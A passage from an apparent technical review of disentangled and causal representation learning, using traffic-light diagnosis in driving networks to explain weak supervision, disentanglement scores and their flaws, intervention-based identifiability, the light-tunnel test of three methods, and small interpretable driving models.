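The models and images in this experiment were far smaller than those used in self-driving cars, so the percentages may not carry over to large networks, but the theorem applies to networks of any size. After 2019, researchers returned to methods that use labels or weaker hints.

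### Pairs that differ in few factors

Some hints take much less work to collect than labels. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives a theory of when such hints guarantee disentanglement. It covers labels for only some factors, pairs of images that share a factor, and pairs in which one image is known to have more of some factor than the other.

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) needed even less information in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They trained the network on pairs of images that differ in only a few factors, without specifying which ones. Such pairs are enough to detect the rotation in the earlier example. Suppose two scenes have the same distance to the car ahead and differ only in brightness. One coordinate changes in the z description, but both change in the w description. A model that has to explain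 every such pair by a change in one coordinate therefore cannot use w.

Their theorem requires independent, continuous factors with a common distribution, unlimited pairs, a known and fixed number of changed factors, and a smooth, invertible relation between factors and images. Which factors change must also vary enough between pairs that, for each factor, there are two kinds of pair in which it is the only factor unchanged in both. If two factors always change together or stay the same together, no pair can separate them.

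In practice the number of changed factors is unknown, so the researchers' algorithm estimates it anew for each pair:

1. The encoder processes both images, and for each coordinate the algorithm measures the divergence between the two resulting distributions.
2. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence. With divergences of 0.1, 0.2 and 4.0, the threshold is 2.05.
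3. It treats every coordinate below the threshold as unchanged and replaces its two distributions with their average, so that both images share one value there.
4. The decoder rebuilds both images, and training proceeds as in a β-VAE.

Because the two images in a pair share the averaged coordinates, the network has to encode whatever differs between them in the other coordinates. Locatello and colleagues compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 trained on single images, across five datasets. The models trained on pairs with this algorithm were consistently better disentangled, especially when few factors changed. They usually did best with β = 1, so the stronger penalty that defines the β-VAE was mostly unnecessary. The researchers could also pick good models by reconstruction error alone, which had not worked for models trained on single images.

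But the researchers had made these pairs themselves from known factors. As a natural source, they suggest neighbouring video frames, such as those of a robot arm. Frames from a moving car are less suitable, because its distance to almost everything changes from one frame to the next. Frames from a car waiting at a junction are better. When the light turns green, the frames just before and after may differ in little except the light, at least until the car ahead moves off.

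### How researchers score disentanglement

Researchers test whether a representation has separated the factors by comparing its coordinates with the known factors of a set of images. Three scores are common, and all run from 0 to 1.

The mutual information gap (MIG) measures how much more informative one coordinate is about a factor than any other. For each factor, it computes the mutual information with every coordinate, subtracts the second-highest value from the highest, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy (a measure of how much the factor varies). The final score is the average over all factors.

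DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) starts with a predictor that estimates each factor from all the coordinates. Its disentanglement score is based on how important each coordinate is for predicting each factor. If there are d factors and pⱼ is the share of a coordinate's importance that belongs to factor j, the coordinate scores 1 + (Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log d. This is 1 if the coordinate helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score is the average over coordinates, weighted by their importance.

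The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the highest average absolute correlation between factors and coordinates that can be obtained by pairing each factor with a different coordinate.

The coordinates z₁ and z₂ would ideally score 1 on MIG, DCI and MCC. The rotated coordinates w₁ and w₂ would score 0 on MIG and DCI, because each is equally informative about both factors. Their MCC would be 0.71, the correlation between each rotated coordinate and each factor. Coordinates that completely mix the two factors can therefore get an MCC that may look respectable.

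In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a longer version of the large comparison, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) found that their seven scores did not always agree on which representations were disentangled, so the choice of score mattered.

### When factors go together

Factors rarely vary independently on the road. At a red light, for example, the cars ahead have usually stopped with their brake lights on while other traffic crosses. This correlation makes separate coordinates harder to learn and recognise.

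*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the true factors are correlated and the prior treats the coordinates as independent, a model can match the data perfectly only if its representation is entangled. For example, if "red light" and "cars ahead stopped" had separate coordinates, the model would sample them independently and generate too many scenes in which traffic flows through a red light. Mixed coordinates can avoid this, so training to match the data will favour them.

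The researchers then trained thousands of models on simple images in which two factors were correlated. In one dataset, which shows an object in a room, they made the object's size rise and fall with the viewing angle. They gave each pair of factors a score, which was higher for pairs that were harder to separate. Under the strongest correlation, size and angle scored 0.38 on average, against a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. Without the correlation, size and angle scored 0.08. In two other datasets the effect was smaller, for example 0.17 against 0.13.

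In the model that the researchers examined most closely, one coordinate tracked size and angle increasing together, and another tracked small departures from that pattern. These coordinates roughly correspond to the sum and difference that ruined the overwriting test in the traffic-light example.

Träuble and colleagues undid much of the mixing with only 100 labelled images. They used the labels to fit a linear formula that turned the two mixed coordinates back into size and angle, which lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels, it fell only to 0.15. A linear formula could fail for factors without a natural order, such as colour, for which a small neural network can do better. Training on pairs also worked well, often giving perfect DCI scores, even though the pairs contained the same correlation.

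*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that correlated factors cannot be stored in independent blocks of coordinates, even when every factor is labelled. Because the light and the stopped cars are correlated, coordinates that record them correctly must be correlated too. The paper instead recommends conditional independence, which allows for the correlation between the factors and penalises only the dependence that remains once a factor's value is known.

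Disentanglement scores can also be wrong. In *Who Guards the Guardians?* (February 2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues tested them on encoders built by hand, so that any error had to come from the score and not from training. One encoder only rescaled each factor, which is perfect disentanglement, and another mixed the factors linearly. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and varied the correlation between the factors.

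| Score | Encoder | What happened with correlated factors |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | mixed | rose to as much as 0.97 |
| DCI | mixed | close to 0 even for moderate mixing |
| MIG | perfect | fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 |

The MCC result is a false positive. If two factors z₁ and z₂ have correlation ρ and an encoder stores z₁ + ½z₂ and ½z₁ + z₂, its MCC is (1 + ρ/2)/√(1.25 + ρ), by the formula that Joshi and colleagues derive. The same encoder therefore scores 0.89 when the factors are uncorrelated and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, because a coordinate that mixes two strongly correlated factors correlates strongly with each.

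For other mixtures, correlation between the factors can lower the score instead. If the coordinates store the sum and the difference of the two factors, a correlation of 0.9 lowers the MCC from 0.71 to 0.60, because the difference then correlates only weakly with either factor. An engineer therefore cannot correct for correlation by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

The MIG result is a false negative, since the encoder was perfect throughout. Joshi and colleagues also count the DCI result as a false negative, because the mixed encoder had kept all the information about the factors. The low DCI score is less of a mistake when judging suitability for the overwriting test, which needs separate coordinates that the mixed encoder did not have. But a score near zero could then mean either a moderate mixture, which a few labels might repair, or a representation with nothing useful in it.

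For correlated factors, Joshi and colleagues instead recommend R², the share of the factors' variance that a regression on the whole representation can explain. R² stays reliable under correlation, but the mixed encoder gets the same perfect score as the disentangled one, because a regression can undo a linear mixture. An engineer can therefore use R² to check whether the colour of the light is somewhere in the representation, but not whether it can be corrected without changing something else.

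MCC fails in two other ways that matter for driving. First, it scores only the coordinates and factors it has paired. When the researchers dropped nine of ten factors and stored the last one perfectly, the score was still 1.0, so a network could get a perfect score without recording traffic lights at all. Second, chance matches inflate the score when there are many coordinates and few test images. Pure noise scored 0.83 when there were as many factors as coordinates and twice as many images as coordinates. The researchers therefore advise reporting the score of a random encoder of the same size alongside that of the encoder being tested.

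The study did not cover discrete factors, such as the state of a traffic light, or encoders trained on data, so its figures can't be used to predict how large the errors would be for a driving network. The figures do show that a high score on ordinary road recordings is weak evidence that the factors have separate coordinates.

Suppose a network has one coordinate that mixes "red light" with "brake lights ahead", and the car runs a red light on an empty road. An engineer who trusts a high MCC assumes this coordinate encodes only the colour of the light. They overwrite it with a value typical of red lights in the recordings, and the car brakes. The engineer concludes that the car had misread the light, but it may have braked because the new value also indicated a stopped vehicle ahead.

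A better test would use scenes that break the usual pattern, such as red lights on empty roads and green lights with a stationary queue. Engineers can stage or simulate these scenes until the factors vary independently, which makes the scores much easier to trust. They should also check each important pair of factors separately, because Träuble and colleagues found that standard scores across all factors did not reveal the one pair their models mixed up.

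## What interventions add, in theory and on a physical device

An engineer who stages a red light on an empty road is intervening, because the light changes without the traffic changing with it. Theorists have proved that enough interventions of the right kind determine the factors behind a set of recordings, even when some factors cause others. But on a physical device with one lamp and five controls, three methods based on such ideas failed to recover the controls from the data.

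### Factors that cause one another

At a junction, a controller decides whether our road has red or green. This phase, P, sets the appearance of the lamp, L, and influences the cross traffic, C, since drivers on the other road go when ours has red. A structural causal model writes this as one equation per variable:

P = ε₀, L = f(P, ε₁), C = g(P, ε₂).

The ε terms are random noise, independent of one another. The lamp's noise might represent dirt or a failing bulb, and the cross traffic's noise might represent whether anyone happens to be coming. The causal graph has arrows from P to L and from P to C.

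L and C are correlated, so a method that assumes independent factors will tend to mix them. A structural causal model assumes only that the noise terms are independent and that each equation can change without the others. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sink and a mirror, which often appear in the same picture, although someone could remove either one without the other. In causal representation learning, researchers try to recover variables like these, and their graph, from raw data such as pixels.

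Interventions reveal the causal arrows. If someone covers the lamp, only L changes. If the controller switches the phase, both L and C change. If a police officer holds back the cross traffic, only C changes.

Squires and colleagues distinguish three strengths of intervention. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes, as when a lamp with a dimmer bulb still follows the phase. A perfect intervention removes the dependence but leaves the variable random, as when a technician tosses a coin to set the lamp to red or green. A do-intervention fixes the variable at one value, such as red.

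The camera records the lamp and the cross traffic but not the controller. Many theorems assume that the observations determine every latent variable and that no unrecorded cause links two of them. Even this small graph violates these assumptions unless something in the image reveals the controller's phase.

In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe identifiability as whether the data determine the latent structure uniquely, apart from ambiguities known in advance. Reordering or rescaling the factors does little harm to the overwriting test, but mixing L with C harms it, and extra data are meant to rule out such mixing. In their framework, every recorded condition eliminates some of the transformations that would otherwise leave the data unchanged. The factors are identified well enough for the overwriting test once only reordering and rescaling are left.

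### One experiment per factor

Squires and colleagues prove how many interventions this takes when everything is linear. Their two-variable example is small enough to check by hand, and it can be read as a traffic scene. Let D be the density of traffic and V the speed of the car ahead, both measured as deviations from their averages. Denser traffic slows the car:

D = ε₂ and V = −D + ε₁,

where the noise terms are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The sensors return two mixtures,

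x₁ = −2V + 2D and x₂ = 2V − D,

and the engineer sees only these.

In terms of the noise, x₁ = −2ε₁ + 4ε₂ and x₂ = 2ε₁ − 3ε₂. A rival account can therefore treat ε₁ and ε₂ as the factors, with no causal arrow between them. Its first factor is V + D, which mixes speed and density. Both accounts give the same variances for x₁ (20) and x₂ (13) and the same covariance between them (−16).

Suppose the engineer now records at a time when density varies less, so that the variance of D drops to ¼. The variances become 8 and 6.25 and the covariance becomes −7, again under both accounts, so an experiment on density alone cannot distinguish between them.

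In a second experiment, the driver ahead picks speeds at random and ignores the traffic, so V = ε₁. This is a perfect intervention on V. The variances of x₁ and x₂ become 8 and 5, and their covariance becomes −6. The rival account cannot produce these values. Changing the variance of V + D leaves the variance of x₁ at 16 or more, because ε₂ still contributes 16. Changing the variance of ε₂ instead can bring the variance of x₁ down to 8, but the variance of x₂ is then 6.25 rather than the recorded 5.

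The factors come from the inverse of the covariance matrix. This inverse is a sum with one term for each latent variable, and each term depends only on that variable's equation. An intervention on one variable therefore changes only that variable's term.

| Recording | Inverse covariance (top left, off-diagonal, bottom right) | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.25, 4, 5 | |
| Density varies less | 6.25, 7, 8 | 3, 3, 3 |
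| Speed chosen at random | 1.25, 1.5, 2 | −2, −2.5, −3 |

In the density experiment, both rows of the change are (3, 3), so its rank is 1. Squires and colleagues prove that a change has rank 1 only if the intervention was on a variable without causes. The row also gives that variable, up to scale, as x₁ + x₂, which equals D. In the speed experiment, neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the variable has a cause. Speed was uncorrelated with density during that experiment, so it must be proportional to the mixture of x₁ and x₂ that is uncorrelated with x₁ + x₂. That mixture is x₁ + 2x₂, which equals 2V. The engineer has recovered both factors up to scale without being told which factor each experiment changed.

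With more variables, the algorithm first finds those without causes, removes them, and repeats the step on the rest. A baseline and one perfect intervention per latent variable always suffice. In the worst case they are also necessary, because if one variable is left without an intervention, another explanation can still fit the data, as happened with speed after the first experiment. Soft interventions achieve less. If the driver ahead had merely paid less attention to the traffic, speed would have stayed correlated with density and the last step would have failed. One soft intervention per variable is still enough to determine which variables are upstream of which.

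A camera image is not a linear mixture of speed and density, and the method also needs a lot of data. In one test, Squires and colleagues generated new data from parameters their method had estimated from recordings of lung cancer cells, so they knew the right answer. The method recovered it, but with between one million and 100 million samples, while the original dataset had 90,000 cells. The linear theory also assumes at least as many measurements as latent variables. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends it to cases with fewer measurements, where one perfect intervention per latent variable is still enough if the noise is not Gaussian.

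### Using video and recorded actions

*CITRIS* (2022) applies the idea to sequences. Each frame comes with a mark for each factor, 0 or 1, showing whether someone has just intervened on it. The encoder turns the frame into latent coordinates, and training assigns each coordinate either to one factor or to a leftover group. A second part of the model predicts a factor's coordinates from the previous frame and that factor's mark. A coordinate that mixed the lamp's colour with the distance to the stop line would depend on both factors' marks, so the model would predict it badly from only one of them.

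The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) explains that CITRIS is guaranteed to recover the part of each factor that the interventions affect. If they change a lamp's colour but never its brightness, CITRIS may encode the brightness outside the lamp's coordinates. The guarantee also requires that, for every pair of factors, the sequence contain moments when exactly one of the two is intervened on.

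CITRIS assumes that a cause in one frame takes effect only in the next. Traffic lights break this assumption because the lamp changes almost at the same instant as the phase, in much less time than passes between camera frames. A successor, iCITRIS, allows effects within a frame, but according to another survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), it needs perfect interventions, while CITRIS can use soft ones.

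BISCUIT, a 2023 method from the same group, does not need the marks. It uses a record of an agent's actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, and assumes that each factor behaves in one of two ways, depending on whether the agent is interacting with it. The method must infer which actions affect which factors, and it can do so only if the factors respond to different combinations of actions.

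### Fewer experiments and limited data

Running one experiment per factor is difficult for a street scene. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) show that the number of experiments needed can grow with the logarithm of the number of factors if each experiment intervenes on several factors at once. This is consistent with the lower bound from Squires and colleagues, which applies to interventions on one factor at a time.

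In this setting, an intervention holds a factor constant throughout a recording. The method first compares what varies in each recording to work out which factors each experiment held constant. It then isolates a factor as the only thing that varies in all the recordings where that factor was free. For every pair of factors, the method needs one recording in which the first is constant and the second varies, and another in which the second is constant and the first varies. Four experiments can cover six factors if each factor is constant in a different pair of experiments, and ten experiments can cover 252.

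Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in the estimated mixing. Their bound roughly halves with four times as much data, whereas the earlier bound they cite needs about sixteen times as much to halve. Both bounds assume that the measurements are a linear mixture of the factors with no added noise. Lee and colleagues further assume a baseline recorded at two noise levels, with a different ratio between the levels for each factor, and a mixture in which no two factors look almost alike. The paper contains no experiments.

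Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, don't assume that the mixture is linear, which brings the theory closer to camera images. They also allow soft interventions on several unknown factors at once, since real environments often change that way. But they need more environments, at least eight for two linked factors compared with three for Squires and colleagues, and they assume Gaussian noise of a particular form in the latent variables.

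The theorem of Ng and colleagues is also weaker in a way that matters for attribution. It recovers the whole graph, but a factor may stay mixed with any cause that also directly causes all of that factor's effects. Suppose the light's colour influences the brake lights ahead, which influence nothing else in the model. The condition then holds trivially, so the brake-light coordinate could still contain some of the colour, although the colour would get a clean coordinate. An engineer who overwrote the brake-light coordinate might change the light's colour as well.

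Most of these theorems assume continuous factors, but the colour of a light is discrete. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) handles factors that are on or off. From 10,000 simulated pictures of balls, each reduced to 256 black or white pixels, the method recovered the exact graph of four factors.

### The light tunnel

Most researchers in this field test a method on data that they generated to fit its assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead uses a physical device, a light tunnel. It is a long box with a lamp at one end. The light passes through two polarising filters, which motors can rotate, to a camera. Sensors along the way measure its intensity. The whole device provides 41 variables, and experimenters can set 32 of them, according to *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation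 in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026).

The test used five known factors: the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs and the angles of the two filters, θ₁ and θ₂. Unless the image is overexposed, pixel values rise almost in proportion to the LED settings. The filters scale the light that reaches the camera by an amount proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) plus a small constant. When the filters are nearly crossed, the lamp looks dim and its colour shifts. Reflections from the filter frames form a ring at the edge of the picture, which reveals the individual angles.

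Gamella and colleagues first checked that the settings could be predicted from the images. They trained a small network on 5,000 images labelled with the true settings, and it predicted the settings of new images with an R² of 0.976. On the images made for CITRIS, R² was 0.914. The researchers warn against comparing these figures with the scores of methods trained without labels. Still, an engineer who can name a factor in advance, such as the colour of a traffic light, can also label it.

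The researchers then tried one method from each of three families. They drew the five settings from causal models they had written to suit each method, so only the step from settings to measurements was realistic. They also ran each method on a simulated version of the tunnel, which turned the same settings into noise-free images and sensor readings.

The first method, contrastive causal representation learning, needs a baseline and one intervention on each of the five factors. It received 10,000 images from each of these six conditions. CITRIS received a sequence of 100,000 steps, 80,000 of them for training. At each step there was a 70% chance that one of the five settings jumped to a random value, and the data included which one had changed.

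| Method and score | Ideal | Real tunnel | Simulated tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: MCC | 1 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive: errors in the graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² for the matching factor | 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: highest R² for a wrong factor | 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

On real images, the contrastive method returned very different graphs from five random starts, even though the researchers used the true number of arrows to decide which ones to keep. (A reversed arrow counts as two errors in the table.) The method did fairly well on the simulated tunnel, but the factors were correlated, which can inflate MCC. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise. The LEDs switch on and off 2,000 times a second, which interferes with the camera in complicated ways, and the strength of the noise depends on the filter angles. Noise is a plausible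 explanation, but the simulator also smoothed out some of the fine reflections around the ring, so the two sets of images differed in more than noise.

CITRIS failed about equally on both versions, so noise cannot be the main reason. Longer training and several other changes did not help. The original procedure uses the true factors to pick the best model, but the researchers skipped this step because nobody would have those factors in practice. They saw no sign that skipping it led to a worse model, and they could not find out why CITRIS failed.

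The third method, multiview learning, is designed to recover the factors shared by different measurements of the same scene. With images and the light sensors near the lamp, it recovered the three colours reasonably well, with R² typically about 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and just under 0.9 for blue. With images and the angle sensors, it failed. These results were the opposite of what the theory would suggest. The light sensors broke an assumption of the method, since different colour settings can give similar readings, while the angle sensors met every assumption and measured the angles almost directly.

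The encoder for the angle sensors had learned the angles, but the one for the images had not. The same image encoder did learn them when trained with labels, with an R² of 0.993. Gamella and colleagues suggest, as a guess made after the fact, that colours are easy to find because an image stores red, green and blue separately, whereas the angles show up only subtly.

The theorems behind the methods are still valid, because they describe what ideal training on unlimited data would produce. Gamella and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of failure. Either an assumption does not hold in the real world, which seems to be why the contrastive method failed, or training does not reach the solution that the theorem describes. For the other two methods they suspect both, and they cannot rule out that another architecture or more data would have helped. They did search over training settings,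 reproduce synthetic results from the original papers and ask the developers of two of the methods for help.

Three methods are a small sample, and the researchers picked them partly because usable code existed. But they made the task easier than it would be on any road. They intervened on every factor, gave CITRIS the identity of the intervened factor at each step, and specified which parts of the multiview method's representation the views should share. They point out that a method that fails here will probably fail on harder systems, though success would not guarantee that it works elsewhere.

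Gamella and colleagues corrected their paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the multiview method, and his colleagues. They fixed a statement about the R² score and clarified that different settings do produce different images. If two settings had produced the same image, no method could have told them apart and the test would have been unfair. They still conclude that all three methods failed, except on the colours in the multiview test.

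Later studies have had more success with the tunnel, but their tasks are easier because the variables are already named. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results at inferring the causal graph from measured variables. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses Gamella and colleagues' dataset to estimate how the red LED affects one light sensor. Neither study tries to find the five factors in the images, which would be the natural follow-up to the 2025 test.

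*Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) comes closest to the engineer's problem. It uses 52 cases from the tunnel to test a method for finding the variable at the root of a disturbance. The method scored 88% when the root cause was among the recorded variables, while a rival method scored 100%. When the researchers hid the root cause, the correct answer became the set of variables that it directly affects. The new method then scored 87%, against 73% for the best rival, but only 63% on the cases with several such variables. By the same rule, if the signal phase causes a failure and the car has no record of the phase, the correct answer would be both the lamp and the cross traffic.

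### Which interventions driving offers

A driving simulator can replay a scene with a red light and change only the lamp, making it dimmer or turning it green, while keeping the cross traffic, the weather and the car's position the same. It can also run thousands of such changes and record exactly what it changed each time, which is the information CITRIS requires. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes traffic scenes in a simulated benchmark of about 200,000 images and three million video frames, all with known factors.

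Even in a simulator, changing only one thing takes some care. *LANTERN* (2026) contains 120 pairs of routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. One route in each pair has a hazard, and the other removes the hazard but keeps the surrounding road users. Random background traffic can also make a route fail, so the researchers reran some of the pairs in separate launches. An engineer comparing two such runs has to rule out background traffic as the cause of any difference.

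Recordings from the road almost never contain a change to the lamp alone. When the light turns red, the signal phase has changed, which also affects the cross traffic, the pedestrians and soon the queue. This is an intervention on the common cause, and it leaves the lamp and the traffic as closely linked as before. A power cut switches off the lamp but also changes how everyone drives. Maintenance comes closest to a clean intervention, for example when a crew replaces an old bulb with a brighter one. This is a soft intervention because the new lamp still follows the phase. The recordings before and after the replacement will also differ in season and traffic.

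The car takes many actions and records them. Braking and steering change its speed, its distance to the stop line and its viewing angle on the signal, so methods like BISCUIT might use these actions to separate those factors. But the car's actions don't change the colour of the light. Drivers also brake because the light is red, so braking is not a randomised intervention on distance.

On a closed track, engineers can switch a real signal independently of the traffic, but only in a limited number of scenes. For other scenes, they would have to train on simulated interventions and hope that the encoder still separates the factors in real images. In the light tunnel, the contrastive method scored 0.89 on simulated images. On real images it scored 0.29, even though it had been trained on real images with an intervention on every factor.

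## Latent factors in small driving networks

In three studies between 2021 and 2024, researchers tried to interpret individual latent coordinates or neurons in driving systems small enough to inspect each one. None of these systems had to obey a traffic light, so the studies can't show directly whether engineers could tell a missed signal from a misread one. But in two of the studies, the researchers also changed or removed internal values and measured the effect on steering, which is a step towards the overwriting test.

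### A monitor for unusual images

A steering network that works in light rain can fail in heavy rain. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, using the CARLA simulator and DAVE-II, a network that turns camera images into steering commands. When they raised the rain to 60%, more than the network was trained on, it steered incorrectly and the simulated car hit a roadside wall.

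They wanted a monitor that would detect such conditions, identify the feature responsible and hand control to a backup. For example, a car could switch from its camera to radar or lidar in heavy rain. In their experiment, the backup was the simulator's autopilot, which steers using built-in information about the simulated world.

The monitor is a β-VAE with 30 latent coordinates, which the researchers trained separately from the steering network. They generated 6,000 images from eight simulated scenes and used 4,000 for training and 2,000 for calibration. Three scenes had different amounts of rain (5%, 40% and 50%) and three had different brightness (9%, 25% and 40%). The other two had no rain and no added brightness.

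Ramakrishna and colleagues searched for the combination of β and number of coordinates with the highest mutual information gap, and chose β = 1.4. They call the result partially disentangled, but its gap was only 0.0018, so on average the most informative coordinate for a feature was hardly more informative than the second. Joshi and colleagues later found that correlated factors can make this score too low, but their perfect encoder still scored about 0.2.

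The researchers then looked for the coordinates that respond to rain:

1. For each image, they calculated how far each coordinate's distribution was from the standard normal distribution, using the same KL divergence as in the VAE's penalty.
2. They took the change in this divergence from one image to the next and averaged it over the scene.
3. They compared the averages across the three rain scenes and ranked the coordinates by how much the average varied.

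They did the same for brightness and kept the top four coordinates for each feature. Three coordinates were on both lists, which left five in total.

| Coordinate | Variance across rain scenes | Variance across brightness scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 20 | not in top four | 0.07 |
| 29 | 0.02 | not in top four |

Coordinate 2 ranked first for rain, so it became the rain indicator, and coordinate 25 became the brightness indicator. But coordinate 2 responded to brightness almost as much as to rain, so the label "rain" overstates how specific it is.

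The ranking can also exclude good coordinates. Suppose a coordinate stays at 0 throughout the scene with light rain and at 2 throughout the scene with heavy rain. It separates the scenes perfectly, but it never changes within either scene, so its variance is zero and the procedure rejects it. A coordinate could also rank highly by responding to the road rather than the rain, because the rain scenes were not all on the same stretch of road.

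### How the monitor scores an image

As the car drives, the monitor scores each image by averaging the KL divergence over the five selected coordinates. It then calculates p, the share of calibration images that score at least as high. If 40 of the 2,000 calibration images do, p is 0.02.

One low p can be chance, so the monitor combines the last 20 values into a quantity called a martingale:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε.

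M is about 0.12 if all 20 values are 0.5, and about 10¹⁷ if they are all 0.01. Because M grows so fast, the monitor uses its logarithm. For every new image, the monitor adds log M − 14 to a running sum, which it never lets fall below zero. When the sum passes 100, the monitor reports an unusual image.

To find the feature responsible, the monitor repeats the calculation for coordinate 2 alone and for coordinate 25 alone, with slightly stricter settings. If only coordinate 2 passes its threshold, the monitor identifies rain as the cause, and if both pass, it identifies both features. If neither passes but the sum for all five coordinates has passed 100, something else about the scene must be new.

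In the plotted runs, the monitor correctly identified rain as the cause when the researchers raised the rain from 40% to 60%, brightness when they raised the brightness from 25% to 60%, and both when they raised both. On a road that was not in the training data, it reported an unusual scene but did not identify rain or brightness as the cause.

The new road was harder over repeated runs. Ramakrishna and colleagues report a precision of 46% for the new road, compared with about 1% for rival monitors. Precision normally means the share of alarms that are right, but the paper gives the formula for recall, the share of real cases that a monitor finds. It is therefore unclear whether the 46% is precision or recall.

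On three of the test scenes combined, the monitor reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97%. An ordinary VAE with five selected coordinates reached 96%, so disentanglement made little difference to this score. It may have mattered more for detecting both features. The ordinary VAE's sensitivity was only 63% for the feature it detected less well, compared with 96% for the β-VAE. But the comparison appears to rest on one trained network per setting, and Locatello and colleagues had already shown how much the random seed can change a representation.

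The alarm came about 13 images, or one second, after the change. The simulated car was moving at half a metre per second. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car would travel about 14 metres in that time.

Ramakrishna and colleagues also used a small part of nuImages, a collection of 93,000 real road images. They trained a monitor on four scenes with both pedestrians and traffic, then tested it on 70 images in which one or the other was missing. The monitor flagged 65 of them as unusual. The pedestrian indicator passed its threshold on all but the first nine images, while the traffic indicator stayed flat.

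It is hard to say whether the traffic indicator was right, because the paper contradicts itself. It describes most of these images as having normal traffic and almost no pedestrians in one place, but traffic as mostly absent in another, in which case the indicator should have responded. The mutual information gap was 0.0006, even lower than in the simulator. The researchers call these results preliminary.

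### Unusual input and wrong actions

The monitor attributes an image's strangeness to a feature, such as rain. That feature may not have caused a wrong action, because the steering network computes its own internal values, which the monitor does not read. If the rain alarm sounds and the car then steers badly, rain is a plausible cause, but the car might have steered badly on that stretch of road in dry weather too. Engineers would have to rerun the scene with less rain to find out.

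A monitor like this would also fail to raise an alarm in many of the cases that matter most. A red light in clear weather is ordinary, so a car that ran one would probably not trigger the monitor. Adding a coordinate for traffic lights would not help separate the causes, because the monitor encodes the image separately from the steering network. Its output would be the same whether the steering network had failed to detect the light or had classified red as green.

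People chose the names "rain" and "brightness" before the monitor ran, when they set these features in the simulator and sorted the scenes by them. They also used judgement to choose how many coordinates to keep, and tuned the thresholds by hand. The labels in nuImages are coarser, so a person first had to decide what counted as medium or high traffic.

### Steering from a VAE's coordinates

*Exploring Latent Pathways* (Bairouk, Maras and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the VAE's coordinates determine the steering. The encoder compresses a 78-by-200-pixel camera image into 32 numbers. A decoder rebuilds the image from these numbers, and a second small network, called a neural circuit policy, uses them to steer.

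A neural circuit policy has four layers. Sensory neurons receive the image features and pass signals to interneurons, which pass them to command neurons. The command neurons also send signals to one another, so they can retain information from earlier images. Motor neurons turn the command neurons' signals into a steering command. Most possible connections between neurons are missing, which makes the network easier to inspect.

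The neurons also differ from those in most networks. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, give the equation behind them. For one neuron with state x, it is

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA,

where τ and A are fixed after training and f depends on the neuron's inputs. If f stays constant, x approaches fA/(1/τ + f) at the rate 1/τ + f. Take τ = 1 and A = 2. With f = 1, the neuron settles at 1 and approaches it at rate 2. With f = 9, it settles at 1.8 and approaches it at rate 10. The input therefore changes both where the neuron settles and how quickly it gets there.

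Bairouk and colleagues used 19 such neurons and trained them together with the VAE on five hours of recorded driving. The training objective was the VAE's usual one plus a term for the difference between the network's steering and the human driver's. Only the KL penalty in this objective could encourage the network to give each factor its own coordinate, and the researchers did not measure disentanglement.

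The system's average steering error was 4.67 on parts of the recordings it had not trained on, compared with 3.22 for a neural circuit policy fed by an ordinary image network. The researchers attributed the difference to a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The VAE is probably responsible, because it also raised the error of a common recurrent network from 3.17 to 4.70. One likely reason is that the VAE has to use its 32 numbers to rebuild the whole image, including parts that don't matter for steering. But the errors varied so much between the ten test portions that none of these differences is certain.

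The test put the car back on the human driver's path at every step, so the system never drove the car, and small errors could not add up and carry it out of its lane.

### How a coordinate gets its meaning

To find out what a coordinate stands for, Bairouk and colleagues change it and compare the resulting images. Their tool decodes one image with the coordinate raised by twice the encoder's standard deviation and another with it lowered by the same amount, then subtracts one image from the other. It keeps the 10% of pixels with the highest values in the difference image. DeepLabV3+, a network that assigns each pixel to a class of object, labels these pixels, and the tool takes the most common classes as the coordinate's meaning. In the published examples, some coordinates affected road edges and others the outlines of vehicles.

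The tool always keeps 10% of the pixels, however little the image has changed, so even a coordinate with almost no effect gets a label. The tool would also be poor at finding traffic lights. An image has 15,600 pixels, so the tool keeps about 1,560, far more than a distant light would cover. If a coordinate changed only the light, most of the pixels kept would be elsewhere, on the road or in the sky.

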